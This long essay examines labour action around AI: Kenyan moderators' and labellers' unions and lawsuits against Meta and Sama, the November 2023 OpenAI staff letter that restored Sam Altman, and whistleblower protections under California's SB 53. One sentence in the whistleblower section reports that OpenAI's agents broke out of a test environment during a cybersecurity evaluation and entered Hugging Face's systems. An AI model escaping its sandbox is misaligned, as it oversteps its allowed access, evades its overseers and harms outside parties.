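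TIME's 2022 investigation centred on Motaung's story and led to lawsuits and a second attempt to unionise. On 1 May 2023 more than 150 current and former workers met at a Nairobi hotel and voted to register the African Content Moderators Union, TIME reported. Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* put the number at 200, moderating in 14 African languages. The workers came from Sama and from Majorel, which moderated for TikTok. Richard Mathenge, who had worked on ChatGPT at Sama and later made a documentary about the union, said in *Data Workers Organizing* that data workers had too long been "treated as different and less than moderators".

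The vote did not itself create a registered union. Context's *Mental trauma* reported later in 2023 that fear and red tape were slowing the union's progress, and it is unclear whether the authorities have ever registered it. Registration matters because the *Labour Relations Act* (2007), in Kenya Law's edition, requires an employer to recognise a registered union once it represents a simple majority of the staff eligible to join. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya, an established union, helped the moderators, according to BHRRC's *Kenya*.

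The new union has no known agreement with any employer, but it achieved more than the Alliance by bringing together people from competing contractors and attracting a good deal of press. In BusinessLIVE's *African content moderators push Big Tech on rights in union move* (2023), a Sama spokesperson said the firm had "applauded" the news. But Sama had left content moderation two months before the vote, so a moderators' union was unlikely to affect it.

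### Meta in the Kenyan courts

Kenyan data workers have put more pressure on Meta through the courts than through bargaining. Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union-busting and poor mental health support. About 200 people then lost their jobs when Facebook's Nairobi moderation hub closed. Perrigo reports that Sama chose not to renew its $3.9 million contract, while Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* attributes the closure to Meta. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued. They said they had been laid off for organising a union and that Majorel had then blacklisted them, according to Reuters' *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024).

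Meta replied that it had no base in Kenya and employed none of the moderators. In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, partly because it earned advertising revenue from Kenyan users. In June another judge found in the larger case that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked on its software. He ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide psychiatric care.

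Neither order lasted long enough to change much. Meta agreed in August to settle through a mediator within 21 days, but the talks failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of buying time. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases against Meta could proceed. But it set aside the orders on working conditions, ruling that the judge had made final orders at a preliminary stage, as The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports. The moderators will probably have to prove again that Meta employed them.

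The former moderators were still waiting for a trial in early 2026. Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reported in February that the court had postponed a ruling in both cases, delaying the trial further. In late April the court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). This was probably the postponed preliminary ruling, not an award of damages. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was still calling for compensation in November, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

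*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a new suit, filed in August 2026 by 30 workers whose tasks included training AI on footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. They want an average of Sh120 million each, nearly $1 million at about 130 shillings to the dollar. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) draws on confidentiality agreements and internal emails in the court file, so the litigation has also put on record material that the workers could not safely have published.

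Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. The courts have been more helpful to workers. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that one ruling lets outsourced workers join unions and benefit from collective agreements.

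### When the client leaves

After it stopped moderating content, Sama focused on labelling images and video, but it still depended on Meta. In April 2026 Meta ended another contract, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Many of those affected trained AI, and they got six days' notice, according to *Kenyan outsourcing company for Meta sacks workers* (2026).

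A client can also take its work to another country. After the Nairobi hub closed, Meta used a contractor in Ghana, where by 2025 moderators were reporting similar psychological injuries and lawyers were preparing similar claims. Conflict arose in the new location, as it did in the car industry Silver studied. But moderation is easier to move than car production, because a car factory takes years and a great deal of capital to relocate, while a moderation office needs little more than desks, computers and people who can read the posts.

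Only the need to read the posts ties the work to particular people. Someone who moderates in Tigrinya is harder to replace than someone who labels English text, because workers in dozens of countries can label English. If data workers have any marketplace power, it is probably strongest in languages that few applicants know and that automatic filters handle badly.

### Labellers, raters and TikTok moderators

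Kenyan labellers now have their own organisation, the Data Labelers Association, whose secretary general is Asia. It wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, a membership drive in a Nairobi park. In October it ran a public webinar on research and journalism about data work, which ISOC Live announced in *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026). There is no sign that any company bargains with the association.

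International bodies are also new. In April 2025, unions from several countries launched a Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi. The alliance asks companies to limit moderators' exposure to traumatic material and keep counselling available after they leave the job. Data Workers United, a separate network of workers, researchers and activists, held its first meeting online in late November 2026, with more than 100 people. It plans to support labour disputes over the next two years and hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

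Both Nairobi's moderators and the new network have relied on outside money. Foxglove, a British legal charity, and the German non-profit Superrr Lab paid for the 2023 meeting, and a philanthropic body linked to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar funds Data Workers United. People earning $1.50 an hour can hardly fund an international organisation through dues. But a union that depends on grants may have to stop operating when its donor's interests change, and it gives an employer weaker evidence of what the workers themselves will sacrifice.

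American raters are better paid but face a similar problem. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, employs people to check and improve the answers of Google's Gemini. Some earned $28 to $32 an hour, while others hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Raters began organising over pay and insecurity with help from the Alphabet Workers Union. Wired reported in September 2025 that more than 200 had lost their jobs the previous month. Two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that GlobalLogic had fired them for speaking up. Google said the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not for Alphabet. Internal documents suggested that raters were also training a system to automate the rating. It is unclear whether the board has acted on either complaint.

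TikTok's moderators in Berlin were in a better legal position because TikTok employed them directly and they had a works council, an elected staff body with rights under German law. In 2025 TikTok planned to close their team of about 150 and pass the work to AI and contractors. Members of the union ver.di went on strike that July over the terms of the job losses, demanding severance worth three years' pay and a longer notice period. German law can require an employer to compensate staff for a closure but not to keep the department open, a limit much like the one in American law.

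TikTok announced several hundred moderation job cuts in London in August 2025, about a week before staff were due to vote on union recognition. The company blamed a global reorganisation and greater use of AI, while the union called the cuts union-busting. Dachwitz reports that Data Workers United still names the German works councils at TikTok, Majorel and Telus as models, along with the first strikes by content moderators in Spain.

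### Why large numbers give little leverage

In the leverage formula, c is very small for most data workers. Sama's last moderation contract with Facebook was worth $3.9 million and supported about 200 jobs. If finding and training each replacement cost $1,000, which is a guess, replacing everyone would have cost $200,000, about 5 per cent of the contract.

The outsourcing firm can also offer its workers little. It can fund a pay rise from its own margin or ask the client for more, and the client can then choose a cheaper bidder. A firm that meets its workers' demands therefore risks losing the contract, and their jobs with it. The AI company has the money, but in law it is usually only the outsourcing firm's customer, which is why so much of the Kenyan litigation has been about who employs the workers.

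Data workers collectively have structural power. Motaung argued in court that moderation was directly related to Facebook's "survival and improvement" (Kenya Law, 2023). To use that power, data workers would have to stop work at many contractors in several countries at once, but most do not know who else does their job. An experienced Venezuelan worker told the launch meeting of Data Workers United that the most important step was to end this isolation.

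Publicity (r in the formula) has worked better than the threat to stop work. After TIME's investigation in 2022, a Lufthansa subsidiary ended its business with Sama, and Sama soon stopped working for OpenAI. But an outsourcing firm can protect its reputation as easily by giving up the work as by improving it. The publicity mostly made the contractor leave, when the workers needed the client to pay for better conditions.

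### Demands about what AI is for

Nearly all these campaigns concern pay, health and job security. One speaker at the Kenyan labellers' event urged them to think "beyond our labor" and fight for the environment too, but the association's demands are about working conditions. Its campaign against non-disclosure agreements also serves the public, because labellers who may speak freely can reveal what companies collect as well as compare wages.

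In March 2026, reports appeared that some Kenyan annotators had to watch recordings from Meta's smart glasses of wearers using the toilet or having sex. The case shows how valuable such disclosures about products could be, because it concerned the privacy of Meta's customers. Meta ended its contract with Sama the next month. The timing looks bad, but it does not show that the disclosure was the cause.

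In 2023 Ed Stackhouse, a rater in the United States who assessed answers from Google's Bard chatbot for the contractor Appen, raised a safety problem more directly. He warned Congress that raters had too little time to check the answers and that this could make Bard dangerous. Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five colleagues soon afterwards, and they challenged the dismissals before the labour board. His warning concerned both workload and product safety, which may be the most natural form for such demands. A rater who must approve a medical answer in a few minutes has both a workplace grievance and evidence that a regulator could use.

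Many data workers cannot object to how their work is used because they do not know. Google's engineers could protest against Project Maven because they found out about it, but The Intercept reported in 2019 that online gig workers, some earning as little as $1 an hour, had labelled images for Google's part of the project without being told what the labels were for.

The most ambitious Kenyan demand about a product came from people it had allegedly harmed. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group are suing Meta for amplifying hatred during the Tigray war. One of them, Abrham Meareg, is the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in 2021 after Facebook posts had targeted him. The plaintiffs want Meta to stop promoting viral hate, pay into a fund for victims and hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages. Mutemi represents both the plaintiffs and Meta's moderators. Meeting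 the hiring demand would also make the moderators' jobs more secure, so a coalition between the two groups could rest on shared interest as well as sympathy. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026.

### Links with AI staff

Engineers and data workers have seldom acted together, and their best-documented joint campaigns were at Google. In 2019 more than 900 Google workers signed a letter supporting contractors who wrote lines for its voice assistant, after the company cut their contracts short. Google then announced that its American suppliers would have to pay staff at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance, but many raters worked too few hours to qualify. Raters at Appen, a Google contractor, won a pay rise in early 2023 with the support of the Alphabet Workers Union, which admits both engineers and contractors. A year later, Google ended its contract with Appen.

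The union has since worked with TechEquity, a campaign group, on *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report about American data workers. It covers low wages, unpaid training, the lack of mental health protection, and workers' views on AI's risks to society and to their own jobs. Timnit Gebru, who lost her post as co-leader of Google's AI ethics team in 2020, founded DAIR, the research institute that helped to start Data Workers United.

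In these campaigns, engineers have not refused to use data produced under bad conditions, although doing so could cost their employers a lot of money. The largest gain was Google's wage rules, but the company dropped them for American suppliers in 2024 because setting another firm's pay and benefits gave the labour board a reason to treat Google as a joint employer that had to bargain.

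## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board of directors resigned and brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. They got Altman back within two days. The staff had much more leverage over OpenAI than the Kenyans who labelled text for ChatGPT's filter, who had almost none. Unlike the Google employees who opposed Project Maven, the staff also had the support of their executives and their company's largest investor.

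### Who could dismiss Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return, but the nonprofit's board kept control (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by late 2023 without getting a seat on the board. Many employees held equity but also had no vote on who ran the company.

A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors are supposed to serve its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 that such a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Schizer was a paid expert witness for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing it for abandoning its purpose. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on that claim. But the case, Musk v. Altman, made public many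 private messages and sworn statements about the crisis.

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without notice or a meeting. Three departures in 2023 left six directors. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. These three outsiders needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever provided it.

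Toner later testified that the directors had no single reason but acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). In a deposition quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), McCauley's examples included Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release and a false statement that company lawyers had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed no safety review. Sutskever had made similar accusations in a 52-page memo to the outside directors, with screenshots mostly from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Most staff did not know about the memo when they had to choose a side.

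### From Friday to Wednesday

The board dismissed Altman by video call on Friday 17 November, announcing only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers also quit. At a staff meeting that day, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether this was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript seen by Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues. The executives also wanted reasons and gave the board a 30-minute ultimatum, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the reporter Keach Hagey.

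Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and on Sunday he came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella (2023) then announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

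The staff letter went out early on Monday 20 November. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signers told the directors "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and said the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations. They demanded that the board appoint two new independent directors, that every existing director then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise the signers "may choose to resign" and join the new team at Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

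Neowin counted nearly 500 names on the letter. A version described by Silicon Republic had 599, though about 700 people had signed by then. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported more than 730, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 out of 770 by the end of Monday. Other sources give final totals of 738 and 745. The differences probably come from the timing of the counts, and they hardly matter, since 738, 745 and 747 are all between 95 and 98 per cent of the staff. By comparison, about 5 per cent of Google's full-time employees had signed the Maven letter.

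Sutskever also signed the letter. He had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. That left D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as the only directors still resisting the staff's demands.

The board gave way late on Tuesday 21 November 2023, California time, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo stayed, although the staff had asked for every member to resign. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and Altman rejoined the board. The company did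 not publish a written report of the investigation.

### Why the threat was credible

Microsoft removed most of the usual risk of resigning. It offered to match the pay of anyone who followed Altman, according to Fortune (2024). Someone who left would still have a salary, the same boss and probably most of the same colleagues. Other firms also wanted OpenAI's staff. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, as another eager recruiter.

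The staff could also have continued much the same work at Microsoft. Heath quotes a court filing in which Musk's lawyers say Microsoft had negotiated rights to all the intellectual property OpenAI developed before or during their agreement, except artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities across the board. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. If the staff had moved, Microsoft would have had the people, the computers and extensive rights to the technology, while OpenAI would have been left with a board and very few people.

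Equity was the main thing Microsoft could not easily replace. In messages disclosed in the lawsuit, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that buying out employees' equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares included. The lower figure averages about $32 million each for 770 people, but most had far less because founders and early staff held a large share of the equity. The messages suggest that Altman's side treated a mass move as a real plan and had begun to work out its price.

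But few of the people involved seem to have wanted to carry out the threat. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), citing Business Insider, says that staff disliked the idea of working for Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic, and worried about losing money. California Insider reported that Nadella testified he had made the offer to stop OpenAI from falling apart and to protect Microsoft's investment. The word "may" in the letter also left every signer free to stay. The threat may therefore have been partly a bluff, but the directors could not safely assume so.

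The leverage formula fits this dispute awkwardly, because the directors were not trying to make money. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati told Altman in a text message that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". Sutskever said in a deposition that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Directors of a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe can imagine cases in which closing its company would serve that purpose, so the remark follows from the structure even though it sounds reckless.

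Microsoft's offer made this position much harder to hold. Closing OpenAI might have slowed the development of AI if the staff had scattered or retired, but if they all went to Microsoft, they would build the same systems under Altman, for a company with shareholders and no nonprofit board above it. The likelihood that another firm would take over the work strengthened the OpenAI staff's threat to leave, whereas at Google in 2018 it had weakened the case for refusing the work. No direct evidence shows that this reasoning decided the matter for the three directors, but Toner later described the choice they faced as either undoing the dismissal or watching the company fall apart.

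### How signatures can cascade

The 740 or so signatures may not mean that the staff were nearly unanimous. A simple model, based on an approach the sociologist Mark Granovetter set out in 1978, shows why. Each person has a threshold, the number of names they need to see on the letter before they add their own. Someone with a threshold of zero signs whatever anyone else does. Suppose the 770 employees divide as follows.

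| Number of people | Names they need to see first | Total after they sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 240 | 500 | 740 |
| 30 | Never sign | 740 |

The first 100 bring in the next 200, who bring in 200 more, and so on until everyone has signed except the 30 who never would. Let F(x) be the number of people willing to sign once x names are on the letter. The count starts at F(0), rises to F(F(0)), and stops when it reaches an x where F(x) = x, which is 740 in the table.

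Now suppose that ten of the first hundred are a little more cautious and will sign only after seeing 100 names. Ninety people sign at the start, and the letter stops there because nobody else has a threshold of 90 or below. A slight change in ten people's caution has reduced the total from 740 to 90. The letter would also end with 740 names at a company where 740 people were willing to sign alone, so the total is the same whether 100 people or 740 would have signed on their own.

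People have several reasons to wait for others to sign. Early signers risk punishment if the campaign fails, and that risk shrinks as the list grows. Each new name also makes staying less attractive, because a research company that has lost most of its researchers is a poor place to work. Once 740 of 770 people have signed, the risk shifts to the other 30, because they are easy to identify and the chief executive they declined to support may be about to return.

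The letter's early signatories were unusually influential. Murati, who had been interim chief executive until the night before, signed first, which could reassure many people that signing was safe. She had also supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Toner testified that she seemed uninterested in telling her team this. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Altman knew about the letter before the board received it, and texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it.

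The rapid growth in the number of signatures does not prove there was a cascade. The letter appeared in the early hours in California, so signatures would have accumulated as people woke and read it, even if each person had decided alone. Someone who waits for others to sign may also be sincere. A researcher might have wanted Altman back from the start but preferred to sign only after hundreds of others had.

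### What the signers wanted

Money is the easiest motive to document. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. The offer was due to close in early December, and nobody had been paid yet. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Thrive suspended the investment within hours of the dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned. The sale went ahead after he came back. Employees would probably have lost their payout if they had kept working quietly under Shear, and might have lost it by moving to Microsoft, so Altman's return was the only outcome that clearly protected it.

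That gives employees a strong financial interest, but it does not prove that money motivated them. The best counterexample is Sutskever, who held about $4 billion in vested shares and had more to lose than almost anyone. He still voted to dismiss Altman, and said in his deposition that he had not been worried about his equity. Almost everyone signed the letter, so the signers must have included recent hires with little or nothing to sell, though they may have hoped for similar payouts later. Comparing how quickly people with large and small holdings signed would help settle the question, but no one has published such a comparison.

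Staff also showed loyalty to Altman. Hundreds of employees posted hearts and the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people" in an online campaign. Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. It is difficult to say how much of the loyalty was to Altman and how much to colleagues who seemed about to leave, since the slogan refers to the company's people and does not mention him.

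The board's silence gave staff good reason to distrust it. The directors followed legal advice and published no examples of what Altman had done. Nadella testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour behind the decision, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever, who had wanted the dismissal, told the same court that his fellow directors had rushed it, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". Staff heard far more from Altman's side than from the board. McCauley testified to reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning staff to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her evidence is second-hand, and she was one of the directors they would have been accusing.

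Of the possible reasons for signing, fear that the company would collapse has the best support in sworn testimony. Sutskever said he signed because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked there on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, also signed, and told the jury she had been afraid her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Neither was expressing confidence in Altman. Campbell's reasoning is especially hard to reconcile with reading the letter as a vote on the dismissal, because she signed for the sake of safety, which the board thought it was defending. However, both were speaking more than a year later and had reason to present a hurried decision in a good light.

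There is less evidence that staff were pressured to sign. Farrow and Marantz reported that colleagues called and messaged some people who hesitated, imploring them to sign. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had lost her board seat because of the letter, so she had an interest in believing that its signers were afraid. But fear would also keep people from confirming her account, and until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested equity if they criticised the company. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by former colleagues as an "accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". These memos make it more plausible that some staff were wary of Altman, but they are not evidence of why anyone signed.

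The motives probably differed from person to person, and many people must have had several at once. A researcher could like Altman, resent the board, want the payout and dread a move to Microsoft. Fear of collapse is the most useful single explanation because it accounts for signatures from people who otherwise disagreed. Each new signature also added to that fear, because it made a collapse more likely if the board held firm.

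### Staff against the board

On a view sympathetic to the staff, they rescued their company and its mission from directors who had misused their power. The board had dismissed a successful chief executive without giving reasons, replaced his successor after two days, and seemed willing to let the company fail. A duty to humanity does not excuse directors from explaining themselves to the people who do the work. A mass move to Microsoft, the practical alternative, would also have been worse by the board's own standards, because it would have put the same research beyond any nonprofit's control. The letter preserved OpenAI under a nonprofit board, and the settlement included an investigation and at first kept Altman off the board.

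Critics of the letter point out that the founders gave the board power over the chief executive so that someone could overrule commercial interests when safety required it. The first time the directors used that power against Altman, employees and investors with billions of dollars at stake forced them to reverse the decision within five days. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible new directors and vetoed at least two, though he described this as making suggestions. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded both her team and the superalignment team, which Sutskever had helped lead and which worked on keeping future models under human control. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees "little chance of another dramatic termination" and thinks the present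 board puts more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors.

The sympathetic view is mainly about what staff intended and the critical view about what they caused, so much of both can be true. On the effects, the critics have the stronger case. OpenAI still has a nonprofit board, but any director who considers dismissing its chief executive now knows that the last dismissal was reversed and that most of the directors behind it left the board. The disbanding of the safety teams is weaker evidence, because the old board might not have prevented it.

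The board shares the blame with the staff for the loss of this check. It had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run an AI company without researchers, and it had done nothing to find out whether they would accept the decision. If the board had shown them even part of Sutskever's memo, or if Murati had told them about her own part in it, some of the early signers might have waited, and a few early signers can strongly influence whether others sign. The directors seem to have regarded their authority as a legal matter, but it depended just as much on the consent of a few hundred people who could all find other jobs within days.

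The letter was the strongest collective action yet in AI, measured by the share of staff who joined and how quickly they won. But it is a poor guide to what AI staff could achieve against their own managers, because executives helped lead it, the largest investor offered everyone a job, and a pending share sale gave employees a reason to want the same outcome. Staff who oppose a military contract or the release of a dangerous model would probably have none of these advantages, and the executives who signed the 2023 letter might oppose them.

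## Staff who speak out about risk, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's staff collected more than 700 signatures to reverse their board's decision, but a disclosure may need only one person because it doesn't require management to agree to anything. The regulator, court or journalist who receives the disclosure then has to check it. Disclosure therefore fails if nobody believes the employee, or if the people who believe them have no power to act.

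A serious flaw in a model may well be reported outside the company even if each employee who knows about it is unlikely to speak. Suppose 200 employees know, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. The chance falls to 18 per cent if the company tells only 20 people, and to 63 per cent if 200 know but fear makes each half as likely to speak. These numbers are invented, and in practice people do not decide independently, since everyone can see what happens to the first colleague who speaks.

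### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which made up much of their pay. Signers also could not reveal that the agreement existed, so the people most free to describe it were those who had refused to sign.

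Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he stood to lose nearly $2 million. The news site Vox revealed the agreements on 17 May. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that Altman had signed a year earlier, which gave OpenAI the power to take equity back.

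OpenAI backed down within a week and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise to them, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Former staff still had to keep the company's secrets. OpenAI had little reason to keep the clause once the public knew about it, and keeping it could have put off researchers the company wanted to hire. A disclosure that threatened a profitable product would probably meet more resistance.

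### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit themselves to four things:

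1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and never punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Give present and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
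4. Refrain from retaliating against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had largely met the request about criticism and pay a few weeks before the letter appeared. Google DeepMind started to meet it only in late 2026. Progress on anonymous reporting has been partial. OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline when the letter came out, and California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Neither gives staff a route to an independent organisation. It is harder to establish whether a company has a culture of open criticism, and in October 2026 this came into dispute at OpenAI.

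No leading company appears to have accepted the request to protect people who publish confidential information. The request is hard for an employer to accept because it would let an employee judge when the other routes had failed. The signers answered that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but should remain free to go to the public until companies create one.

### What the law protects

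Most American whistleblower law protects people who report that someone has broken a law. An employee who believes a model could help someone make a biological weapon may have no violation to report, because few laws state how safe a model must be. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a federal statute protects warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if government employees make them. In the private sector, federal protections cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations. Federal trade secret law has a similar gap, because it lets people disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer only to report a suspected violation of law.

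In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected a hypothetical employee who had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government body.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes the gap at companies that train the most powerful models. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, these companies may not prevent a "covered employee" from disclosing a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or punish the employee for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority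 to investigate.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that harmed hundreds of people in separate conversations would probably not meet this definition.

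Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff are protected only when they report a breach of SB 53 itself. The boundary is unclear, so an engineer who finds a danger outside their own duties may not know which group they belong to. Changes to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and this excludes most data workers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

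| Disclosure | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher warns the attorney general of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Yes |
| A salesperson gives the same warning | Probably no |
| A salesperson reports that the company has violated SB 53 | Yes |
| A contractor who rates model answers gives either warning | No |
| A safety researcher gives the warning to a journalist or an outside evaluator | No |
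| A researcher on a British contract warns the attorney general | No |

California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and allows an employee who wins a retaliation case to recover legal fees. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and inform its officers and directors at least quarterly, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. It does not have to inform an officer or director whom the report accuses. Employers must also remind staff of their rights in writing every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). These rules should make it harder for directors to claim that nobody told them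 about a danger, though directors can still choose not to act.

Congress has considered broader protection. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect disclosures of a substantial and specific danger without California's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in late August 2026.

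A federal law could also weaken California's SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft, probably the Great American AI Act, that would override state AI laws for three years. It is unclear whether the draft would affect SB 53's employment provisions.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang, a programme manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is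 safe enough to use.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not specify them. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

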